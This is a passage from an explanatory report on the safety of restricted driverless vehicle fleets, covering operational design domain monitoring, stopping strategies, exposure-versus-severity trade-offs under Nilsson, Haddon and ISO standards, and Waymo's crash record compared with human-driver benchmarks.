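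The researchers chose 232 conditions, including road markings, signs, weather and damaged surfaces, and collected ten images of each. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a plain list of the conditions, it identified the right one in 40 percent of images. It reached 73 percent with the best method, which divided the list among five specialised prompts and had the model reason step by step. With that method, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached 67 percent, and the smaller Molmo model reached 45 percent. In another method, GPT-4o had to identify the type of street and then choose only from conditions that fitted it. Its score fell to 22 percent, because a mistake about the street could rule out the right answer.

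The models did better on a second set of images with broader and more familiar categories, such as buildings and standard signs. GPT-4o found 92 percent of the objects and Gemini 98 percent, but 18 percent of GPT-4o's detections and 29 percent of Gemini's were wrong. Ünal and colleagues warn that a false detection can make a vehicle stop unnecessarily, which is dangerous in dense traffic. Even if a monitor checked the domain once a second and raised a false alarm only once in 10,000 checks, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles would have about 360 false alarms an hour.

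The researchers judged 73 percent too low for a vehicle to rely on the models alone, but useful for auditing a route in advance, when a person can check the results. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. But most of the 2,320 photographs showed their subject clearly in daylight, and a camera on a wet road at night would give the models much harder images.

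### Conditions the engineers did not foresee

A domain monitor checks only the conditions its engineers chose. With a rain sensor but no way to detect spilled diesel, it will report a dry road as normal while the tyres are losing grip. Similarly, an image classifier may assign an unfamiliar object to one of its existing categories with high confidence. As *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* acknowledges, a vehicle could therefore meet weather it cannot tolerate without identifying any reason to stop.

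One remedy is to detect unfamiliar data without listing in advance what could make it unfamiliar. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish this from domain monitoring in a study of software that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. A domain monitor checks conditions such as position and weather against the specification. An *out-of-distribution* monitor compares each image with the training data and rejects those that differ too much. It might reject an image of an oddly painted runway even when every listed condition meets the specification.

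However, how unfamiliar the data is only roughly indicates how likely a model is to fail. A model may handle a new kind of image well and fail on one that closely resembles its training data. Dario and colleagues therefore add a third type, which checks the model's internal activity or output for signs that it is about to make a mistake. One such sign might be an object that vanishes from one video frame and reappears in the next. They recommend combining the three because each misses problems that another may catch.

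*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains why a vehicle can be unsafe even inside its domain. Training only approximates the domain and covers parts of it poorly. Uber's test car was in one of those parts when it killed Elaine Herzberg on a permitted route in ordinary weather.

An undetected exit from the domain may also cause no trouble for a while. For example, the vehicle may drive well on a road with nowhere safe to stop, giving no warning of the danger. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* calls this state "fail-unsafe", because if something breaks, nobody can guarantee that the vehicle will reach a minimal risk condition.

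### Stopping in the wrong place

A vehicle that correctly detects that it is leaving its domain can still create a danger by stopping. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal American crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so it is unclear why the cars had stopped.

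Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) argue in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* that vehicles need a hierarchy of stopping conditions for different faults. A vehicle with one failed camera might drive slowly to a depot, while one that has lost its steering may have to stop where it is. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues showing that when and how a vehicle stops after a fault both affect safety. The vehicle therefore needs enough working equipment after a fault to reach a better stopping place than its own lane.

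A hierarchy designed for one vehicle may not be enough when a whole fleet has the same problem. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo said that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 on the day of the power cut. Sometimes, though, a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it should proceed. The power cut led to so many requests at once that staff answered late, and cars waited in the road.

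A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 600 cars each ask for help once every two hours of driving, and a staff member needs 30 seconds to answer each request. The company gets about five requests a minute, which three people can handle. Now suppose a power cut makes each car ask after every five minutes of driving. Even ten people, answering 20 requests a minute, could keep only about 100 cars moving. The other 500 would be waiting, many of them at junctions.

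The Northgate taxis would do worse in a power cut after dark. A roundabout needs no electricity to slow traffic, but the taxis' domain includes night only with street lighting. Every taxi on the road would therefore leave its domain at the same moment and need to stop. Although each would be following its domain statement correctly, together they could block the district's streets to ambulances and fire engines.

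After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests for help in the next outage. But an earthquake might bring down the mobile network as well as the power, and then the cars could neither receive that information nor ask for help.

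## Do domain restrictions reduce exposure to danger or limit the harm done?

If Northgate's taxis pull over when the street lights fail, they drive fewer miles in the dark. This helps people who would otherwise have crossed in front of them, but not someone a taxi hits before it stops. A permanent speed cap of 30 km/h would make that collision less severe whether or not the lights were on. Domain statements list both kinds of rule together, although the first reduces exposure to danger, the second limits harm, and they fail in different ways.

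### Exposure, crash rate and severity

Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, a Swedish thesis, divides a road safety problem into exposure, risk and consequence. For serious injuries, the formula is

$$\text{serious injuries} = \text{exposure} \times \frac{\text{crashes}}{\text{exposure}} \times \frac{\text{serious injuries}}{\text{crashes}}$$

Nilsson pictures the number of people hurt as the volume of a block whose width, height and depth are exposure, risk and consequence. Exposure is the amount of travel, risk is the number of crashes per unit of travel, and consequence, more often called severity in road safety, is the number of people hurt per crash. Halving any one of them halves the number of people hurt if the other two stay the same. Multiplying the three gives the number hurt by definition, so the formula can't predict anything on its own, but it helps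 in working out what a safety measure changes.

The unit of exposure affects the comparison. In Swedish data from 1997 to 1999, pedestrians suffered nearly three times as many injuries per kilometre as car drivers, but less than a fifth as many per hour. A speed-capped fleet takes more hours to cover the same distance, so its record will look better per hour than per kilometre.

Nilsson sorted common measures by the factor they change and found that speed affects all three factors. Slower cars crash less often and less severely, and the longer journeys discourage some travel. In his *power model*, the number of injury crashes varies with the square of average speed, serious and fatal crashes with its cube, and fatal crashes with its fourth power. A 10 percent drop in speed should cut injury crashes by 19 percent and fatal crashes by 34 percent.

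In 1979 Sweden lowered the speed limit on some roads from 110 to 90 km/h, and average speed fell from 105 to 94 km/h. Injury crashes fell by 25 percent and fatal crashes by 52 percent, although the confidence interval for the fall in fatal crashes ran from 10 to 90 percent. A model that estimates changes in crashes from changes in average speed predicted falls of 20 and 36 percent. Later researchers found that this model fits rural highways and freeways better than city streets, where robotaxis do most of their driving.

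### Haddon's ten strategies

Another way to sort safety measures starts from the energy that injures people. Haddon, in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, published in 1980, listed ten strategies for reducing the damage from any hazard. He was a physician who had run the American government's road safety agency and then led the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In shortened form, with examples mostly from traffic, the strategies are:

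1. Do not create the hazard (cancel the trip).
2. Create less of it (drive more slowly).
3. Prevent its release (stop a parked car from rolling away).
4. Control how fast or where it is released (brake).
5. Separate it from people in time or space (drive where nobody walks).
6. Put a barrier in between (a guardrail).
7. Change its basic qualities (a roadside pole that breaks away when a car hits it).
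8. Make people more resistant to it (treat brittle bones).
9. Begin to counter the damage (send an ambulance).
10. Repair and rehabilitate.

An operational design domain mostly works by ruling out trips, lowering speed or keeping the vehicle away from people. The other strategies on Haddon's list are largely for those who build vehicles and roads or treat the injured, so a company that relies on the domain alone leaves out most of the list.

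### The ratings in ISO 26262

Carmakers already use similar factors to decide how carefully to engineer a vehicle's electronics. Under ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in these systems, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains that controllability means the driver's ability to avoid the harm, not that of the electronics. The more dangerous combinations of ratings each require a level of rigour from A to D. ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, adopts the same terms, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023).

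In these standards, exposure means how often a vehicle is in a situation where a particular failure would be dangerous. For a headlight failure, only driving in the dark counts. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) describes predicting exposure as one of the harder parts of the rating.

A driverless car has nobody on board to correct it. From automation Level 3 upwards, controllability will generally get the worst rating, C3, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). Designers can then lower the required rigour only by reducing severity or exposure, and under ISO 26262 a one-class reduction in either has the same effect. For example, an uncontrollable hazard that could kill and arises very often requires safety integrity level D, and reducing either its severity or its exposure by one class lowers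 the requirement to level C.

Lowering exposure by one class is not obviously equal in value to lowering severity by one class. The standard's guidance puts the top exposure class above 10 percent of operating time and the next class at 1 to 10 percent. A company that cut night driving from 15 percent of its hours to 5 percent could therefore get the same relaxation of safety requirements as one that made a probably fatal failure survivable.

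ISO 26262 also does not require adding up the risks from different hazards, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out. A restriction could therefore improve one hazard's rating while increasing total harm, for instance by sending freeway traffic past schools.

### What each restriction changes

The table sorts common domain restrictions using Nilsson's factors, with exposure counted in miles.

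| Restriction | Exposure | Crashes per mile | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped area | Removes miles on unmapped roads | Falls if the map helps the vehicle prepare | Depends on the roads inside the area |
| No freeways | Removes freeway miles, may add street miles | Often rises, because streets have junctions and pedestrians | Usually falls with speed |
| No bad weather | Removes wet, icy or foggy miles | Usually falls | May fall, because brakes work better on dry roads |
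| No night driving | Removes dark miles | Usually falls | May fall, because the vehicle detects people sooner |
| Speed cap | May fall, because trips take longer | Usually falls | Falls |
| Separation from pedestrians | Removes encounters but not necessarily miles | Falls | Usually falls, because pedestrians have no protection |

Most of these restrictions change two factors, and the speed cap can change all three, though they do so in different ways. When a fleet stops driving in fog, its average crash rate falls because it no longer drives its most dangerous miles, but each remaining mile is as dangerous as before. A speed cap also makes the remaining miles safer.

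Keeping automated vehicles away from pedestrians counts as lowering the crash rate if exposure is measured in miles driven, but as lowering exposure if it is measured in encounters with pedestrians. It can also reduce the average severity of injuries. In Swedish police records for 1999, 5.8 percent of injured pedestrians died, compared with 2.4 percent of injured car occupants.

Excluding freeways is the hardest restriction to judge. Speeds are high, but everyone travels in the same direction and pedestrians are not allowed. On Sweden's main European routes between 1992 and 2000, motorways had about half as many injuries per vehicle-kilometre as other roads and about half as many deaths per injury, so they had about a quarter as many deaths per vehicle-kilometre. A company that moved its vehicles from such a motorway to the old trunk road beside it would probably make its service more dangerous.

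### A fleet with invented figures

Suppose a fleet drives 8 million miles a year on streets and 2 million on freeways. On streets it has one crash per million miles, and 2 percent of the crashes cause serious injury. On freeways it has 0.5 crashes per million miles, and 6 percent are serious. All these figures are invented. The expected number of serious crashes a year is

$$8 \times 1 \times 0.02 + 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.06 = 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22$$

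or about one every four and a half years. The company considers three changes.

| Change | All fleet crashes | Serious fleet crashes | Serious crashes, including trips that people drive instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Move the freeway miles to streets | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cap street speeds, halving severity there | 9 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Drop the freeway trips | 8 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

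Moving the freeway miles to streets produces more crashes but slightly fewer serious ones. The reduction in serious crashes depends on the street routes being about as long as the freeway routes. If the street routes are 50% longer, the fleet drives 3 million extra street miles instead of 2 million, and the number of serious crashes returns to 0.22.

The speed cap does best, even though the calculation ignores any crashes the cap prevents. A moderate cap might be enough to halve the number of serious crashes. In Nilsson's model, a 20 percent drop in average speed reduces serious crashes to 51 percent of their original number (0.8 cubed), partly because fewer crashes happen at all. The effect may be smaller on city streets.

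Dropping the freeway trips reduces the fleet's own serious crashes by 27 percent. But if the passengers drive the same 2 million miles themselves, at twice the fleet's crash rate and with the same severity, they have 0.12 serious crashes. That raises the total to 0.28, which is 27 percent more than when the fleet served the freeway trips.

### Displaced risk

The 0.12 serious crashes are displaced risk, which a restriction moves onto somebody else's trips. They would not appear in the company's safety record. Nilsson notes that researchers rarely study how safety measures change the amount of travel.

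How much risk a restriction displaces depends on what the passengers do instead. If people drive half of the dropped freeway miles and nobody travels the other half, the total stays at 0.22. If passengers take a bus, the total is probably lower. Nilsson reproduces European figures from 1999 of 0.08 deaths per 100 million person-kilometres by bus, 0.8 by car and 7.5 on foot. If the fleet drives worse on freeways than the people who would replace it, dropping the trips reduces the total harm.

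Excluding night driving from an automated vehicle's domain could leave those trips to particularly bad drivers. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, cite studies in which between half and three-quarters of the drivers who apparently caused their own fatal crashes had been drinking. Those studies are old, but an automated taxi service that closes at dusk still removes one alternative to driving home drunk.

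A speed cap can also displace risk, because some passengers will leave a slow service for human-driven cars. In the invented fleet, each million street miles under the cap produces 0.01 serious crashes. The same miles would produce 0.04 if people drove them without the cap and at twice the fleet's crash rate. The cap's benefit would disappear if about 2.7 million of the 8 million street miles, or one in three, moved to human drivers. A modest cap is unlikely to lose that many passengers, but one that doubled journey times might.

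### Distance and force in robot safety

Factory designers face a similar choice when people work beside robots. The February 2025 edition of the main safety standard, ISO 10218, incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a previously separate specification for robots that share a workspace with people, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). The methods it covers include *speed and separation monitoring* and *power and force limiting*.

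With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as somebody approaches, so that it is stationary before they can touch it. The distance at which it reacts has to allow for the person's movement as well as the robot's. Suppose a worker walks towards an arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. If the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, the worker covers 64 cm and the arm about 25 cm. The robot must therefore start reacting when they are at least 89 cm apart, plus a margin for measurement errors.

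Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch people but limits how hard it can press or strike. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, says such robots usually work without a fence. ISO/TS 15066 set its force limits near the onset of pain. For example, the limit is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kg, if the robot traps a person's chest. Road safety researchers, by comparison, commonly accept a 10 percent risk of serious injury in a crash.

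If a scanner fails to detect a worker, separation monitoring gives no protection, while a force limit still works. But a force-limited arm has to move gently even when the room is empty, whereas a robot that monitors separation can work at full speed until somebody comes near. Force limits also give little protection if the arm is holding a knife, so ISO (2025) includes requirements for the shape and surfaces of the tools at the end of the arm.

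The 2025 edition also sorts robots into two classes by mass, maximum force and maximum speed, according to IDEC, a maker of industrial controls. The safety functions of the lighter, weaker and slower robots must meet less strict requirements. ISO 26262 similarly allows less strict requirements for a less severe hazard, but a description of a car's operational design domain does not normally relax other conditions for a vehicle that can do less harm.

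### Population and size in drone rules

Drone regulators use a grid to set out the trade-off between exposure and severity. JARUS, a group of aviation authorities, publishes a method for assessing drone flights that fall between hobby use and fully certified aviation. In its *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024), the basic ground risk depends on the drone's size, its maximum speed and the density of people below. Operators can then claim credit for measures that reduce the risk before or during the flight, or that soften an impact.

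CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class* has a grid of risk classes based on drone size, speed and population density. A drone up to 1 metre across, flying at up to 25 m/s (90 km/h), is in class 5 over an area with just under 5,000 people per square kilometre. A 3-metre drone flying at up to 35 m/s is in the same class over an area with just under 500. Over most of the grid, a tenfold increase in population density raises the class by one, as does one step up in size and speed.

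The reason is the *critical area*, roughly the area of ground where a crashing drone would hit anyone present. EASA's *Guidelines for the calculation of the critical area of Unmanned Aircrafts*, a draft from the European aviation regulator, gives 8 square metres for a 1-metre drone and 80 for a 3-metre one. The smaller area contains 0.04 people on average at 5,000 people per square kilometre, and the larger one contains the same number at 500 people per square kilometre.

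This number can be turned into a limit on how often the drone may crash. JARUS aims for less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. If nobody had shelter and everyone in the critical area died, a drone that hit an average of 0.04 people per crash could crash no more than once in 40,000 flight hours. Over a place ten times as crowded, the limit would be once in 400,000 hours.

Some limits in the grid work almost entirely through one factor. A drone of up to 250 grams that flies no faster than 25 m/s is in class 1 however many people are below, because it can do little damage. A 40-metre aircraft flying at up to 200 m/s is placed as low as class 3 if the operator controls the ground beneath it and keeps uninvolved people away.

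JARUS plans for the possibility that a drone will leave its intended flight area. A contingency volume surrounds that area, and a drone that enters it must try to return. Beyond the contingency volume is a buffer for the risk on the ground. The operator must also consider the neighbouring area, because the strength of containment required depends partly on how many people live there and whether crowds gather outdoors within 1 kilometre. A flight over an empty field therefore needs stronger containment if there is a stadium next to it.

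The taxonomies for cars have no equivalent rule. Northgate's statement would be the same whether there were warehouses or a school on the streets just outside its boundary. A grid for cars could combine speed and mass with the number of pedestrians nearby. The Swedish expert group's limits for towns already come close to this, since they are much lower where people could step out unseen.

### Errors that nobody foresaw

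Designers can exclude a danger only if they know about it and the vehicle can recognise it. Otherwise, the vehicle drives on and the restriction gives no protection. Limiting the severity of harm takes less foresight. Baker and Haddon point out that airbags and guardrails save lives whether a crash begins with a drunk driver, a burst tyre, failed brakes or ice.

Uber's fatal crash in Tempe shows how a speed cap could limit the harm an automated car does. The designers had not allowed for Elaine Herzberg crossing where she did, and the car hit her at 63 km/h. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, an average pedestrian's risk of serious injury at that speed is about 80 percent. If a permanent cap had held the car to 40 km/h, that risk would have been about 33 percent even without braking, and the designers would not have needed to foresee her crossing. But the road was wide and fast, so the cap would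 have slowed every trip there and put the car at risk of being hit from behind.

Haddon argued more broadly that people can often reduce harm without knowing its exact causes. One of his examples was pasteurisation, which makes milk safer even if nobody knows which germs are in it. Another was evacuating people from around a burning chemical plant without knowing which chemicals are in the smoke. Evacuation reduces exposure, so exposure limits can also protect against causes that nobody has identified, as long as somebody knows roughly where the danger is.

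A speed cap that depends on conditions, such as the wet-weather limit for Northgate's taxis, has the same weakness. The taxis' general limit of 50 km/h works without a rain sensor, but unlike a guardrail, it still relies on the vehicle's own software.

Each kind of limit can reduce the harm that the other fails to prevent. Suppose a company excludes fog, but its vehicles fail to detect it on one foggy mile in five. If those miles are no more dangerous than the others, the exclusion prevents 80 percent of the harm in fog. A permanent cap that halves severity prevents 50 percent, and both together prevent 90 percent. In practice the exclusion would probably prevent less than 80 percent, because a sensor that misses fog may also miss a pedestrian.

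Limiting exposure is better than limiting harm where something other than the vehicle supplies the energy. Of the 26 car occupants Swedish police recorded as killed or injured in collisions with trains in 1999, 13 died. Slowing the car would hardly change the force of such a collision, so the car has to stay off the track when a train is coming. Heavy lorries pose a similar but less severe problem. In the same records, 4.9 percent of the car occupants injured in collisions with lorries died, compared with 1.5 percent in collisions between cars.

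The main objection to a permanent cap is that it lengthens trips on which nothing would have gone wrong. Suppose the invented fleet averages 20 mph on streets and the cap reduces this to 18. Each year, the fleet would then spend about 44,000 more vehicle-hours driving its 8 million street miles and have 0.08 fewer serious crashes, which is roughly 63 years of extra driving time for each serious crash prevented. Tingvall and Haworth would reject the comparison, since under Vision Zero a society may not trade life and health for other benefits, but a company that sells journeys has to consider it.

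A more selective speed cap would add less driving time per serious crash prevented. If half of the serious street crashes happened on a tenth of the street miles, capping only those miles would add about 13 years of driving time for each one prevented. However, the company would first have to identify those miles, and the cap would not protect a child who ran into the road on a street marked as quiet.

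## What do the crash records of restricted driverless fleets show?

Waymo is the only American operator that publishes enough data to replace the invented fleet's figures with real ones. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, including many bumps that a human driver would never report, but not how far the vehicles drive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that Waymo releases its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the other fleets' crash rates per mile.

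### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. They had 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In Waymo's next update, through June, the total was 271.3 million miles and the rates had hardly changed.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo, to March | Humans, to March | Waymo, to June | Humans, to June |
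|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo counts these crashes regardless of fault. The June figures imply that its cars had about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected for human drivers, and 3 serious ones, compared with about 58. If the proportion of injury crashes that were serious had been the same as for human drivers, Waymo would have had about 10 serious ones. Its crashes therefore seem to be milder as well as fewer, although Waymo includes any alleged injury in its own count, which adds mild cases to its side of the comparison.

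The estimated reduction in airbag crashes has stayed about the same as Waymo's fleet has grown. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported 13 airbag crashes in Phoenix and San Francisco through 2024, compared with the 78 Waymo expected from human drivers. That was a reduction of 83 percent. By June 2026, the reduction across all Waymo's cities was 82 percent.

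### How the benchmark allows for the domain

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues built the human benchmark in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2024) from police records and estimates of traffic volume. They included only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and left out freeways. They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes because a collision between two human-driven cars is a crash for both drivers. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet with the first number would overstate its crash rate relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

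Waymo's researchers assume that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that assumption, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82 to about 74 percent. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries are not adjusted for underreporting.

A county average is still a poor match for a taxi service that does much of its driving downtown. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, a Waymo study, divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. They then weighted the human crash rate in each cell by the fleet's mileage there:

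$$B = \frac{\sum_s m_s \lambda_s}{\sum_s m_s}$$

Here $\lambda_s$ is the human crash rate in cell $s$, $m_s$ is the number of miles the fleet drives there, and $B$ is the benchmark. Suppose people drive 90 percent of their miles in suburbs, where they have 2 crashes per million miles, and 10 percent in a city centre, where they have 10. Their average is 2.8. If a fleet drives half its miles in the centre and half in the suburbs, the right benchmark is 6.

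In San Francisco, this reweighting raised the human rate of police-reported crashes by 38 percent, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. The rate rose by 21 percent in Los Angeles and 14 percent in Phoenix. By mid-2024, Waymo was therefore concentrating its driving in places where people crash more than average. Its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco, however, were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with fewer human crashes per mile, and reweighting at that stage lowered the benchmark. An unadjusted county average would have made the fleet look safer relative to human drivers than it was at first, and less safe later.

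*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo still uses the same method, which relies on annual traffic averages and so doesn't account for the time of day. That could matter because the San Francisco fleet drove 40.5 percent of its miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., while human drivers drove 24.1 percent of theirs in those hours.

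Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, filled this gap with hourly traffic data for 127 million Waymo miles. They estimated that people driving in the same places and at the same times as the fleet would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Compared with this benchmark, Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 90 percent fewer serious or fatal ones. Leaving out the time of day does not seem to have made the fleet look safer than it was.

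According to Waymo's time-matched study, *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), 189 of the 359 injury crashes that the fleet avoided would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when more human drivers are tired or drunk. Avoiding these crashes benefits a city, but a sober, attentive human driver would also have avoided some of them.

Weather is harder to match. Waymo suspended driving in heavy fog, heavy rain and blowing sand, but nobody records how far people drive in such conditions. The human benchmark therefore includes crashes in weather that kept the fleet off the road. Chen and colleagues note that such weather was fairly rare where Waymo operated, which limits the bias.

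### Which crashes remain

The June update breaks injury crashes down by type.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
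| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

A roundabout also prevents many intersection crashes, but it does so for everyone who uses the junction, whereas Waymo's cars prevent only crashes they would have been in.

Front-to-rear crashes fell least and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, another driver hits the Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind only 40 percent less often, and the sample was too small to rule out no difference. Smooth braking may help the driver behind, but Waymo's software can't control whether that driver is paying attention.

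Waymo estimates that in 41 percent of the collisions it reported under the federal order, no vehicle's velocity changed by as much as 1 mph (1.6 km/h). This figure excludes crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A change in velocity (delta-v) that small usually means a dent or a scratch. Waymo calculates delta-v from its cars' sensor data, but says nobody can yet estimate a comparable figure for human drivers with much certainty. People seldom report such minor collisions, and the crash recorders in ordinary American cars don't have to save data when the change in velocity is below about 5 mph (8 km/h).

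The 41 percent is weak evidence that automated driving makes crashes milder, because human drivers may have just as large a share of trivial bumps. The share also depends on the reporting rules, which NHTSA relaxed for minor damage in June 2025. The airbag and serious-injury rates are better evidence because police record those outcomes for human drivers too.

### Independent assessments

Teoh and colleagues avoided Waymo's assumption about unreported crashes. They removed duplicates from the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, then read each crash description to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors. Only 22 percent of the 736 crashes in the final sample met that standard, even counting doubtful cases.

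Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That was 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06, and Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower than the human rate. The method depends on judgement and on Waymo's own mileage count, but its results match the company's research in the direction and rough size of the difference.

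In San Francisco, the comparison with human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their benchmark is an average for the whole urban area, including Oakland, and doesn't adjust for unreported crashes or give busy districts extra weight. They also excluded minor complaints of pain from Waymo's count. By their figures, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76 percent below the human rate, compared with 90 percent by Waymo's figures.

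Insurance claims are another check, because they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by researchers at Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, who compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. It had 86 and 90 percent fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. But liability claims mostly reflect crashes that somebody blames on the insured driver, so they favour a fleet whose typical crash is another car running into it.

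Waymo's injury rate is lower partly because many of its cars have nobody on board. Teoh and colleagues found that 48 percent of the Waymo cars in the driverless crashes they studied were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers more severe driverless crashes from all operators. Someone was injured in 28 percent of them, compared with 66 percent of similar crashes with human drivers. When the automated vehicle was occupied, the injury figure was 44 percent, so empty vehicles explained about 42 percent of the gap.

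Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is good reason to think that empty cars explain only a small part of the fall in crash rates. Empty miles matter more if the aim is to move people. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If the same were true of the whole fleet, it would have about 1.34 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles, which is 64 percent below the human rate instead of 82 percent. Human taxi drivers also drive empty between fares, so this adjustment is too harsh for a comparison with taxis.

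### Deaths and other rare outcomes

Nobody can yet show from the crash record that driverless cars kill fewer people per mile. In the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

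Over 271.3 million miles, the same rate gives about six fatal crashes. At least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymos by the end of 2025. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck him. Even if these were the only fatal crashes through June 2026, a fleet with the human death rate would have about a 6 percent chance of having two or fewer. A fleet with half the human rate would probably need about 725 million miles to show a clear difference.

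The choice of benchmark also matters. Waymo's researchers found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston.

Waymo has also simulated how its software would have behaved in fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Simulations of old human crashes cannot reveal new kinds of crash that a machine might cause, such as the one in San Francisco in which Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

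Small numbers are also a problem for less severe crashes once researchers divide them by city or type. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but its benchmark predicts only about two there, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15 percent of the time. In Los Angeles the benchmark predicts about ten, so a record of zero is very unlikely to be luck.

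Similarly, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent above the human rate, while Waymo later reported 86 percent fewer cyclist injury crashes than expected (nine against 65). Waymo's figure is more informative, because the earlier one is based on three crashes and has a confidence interval from 62 percent below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate.

### Other fleets

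Teoh and colleagues judged 50 of Cruise's crashes and 10 of Zoox's to be serious enough to report to the police, counting trips both with and without a human driver. They lacked consistent mileage data, so they couldn't tell whether Zoox had fewer such crashes because it drove more safely or because it drove less.

Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared crash rates in San Francisco for Waymo, Cruise, automated cars with a human supervisor, and human ride-hail drivers. Waymo's driverless rate was lower than that of the ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's was significantly higher.

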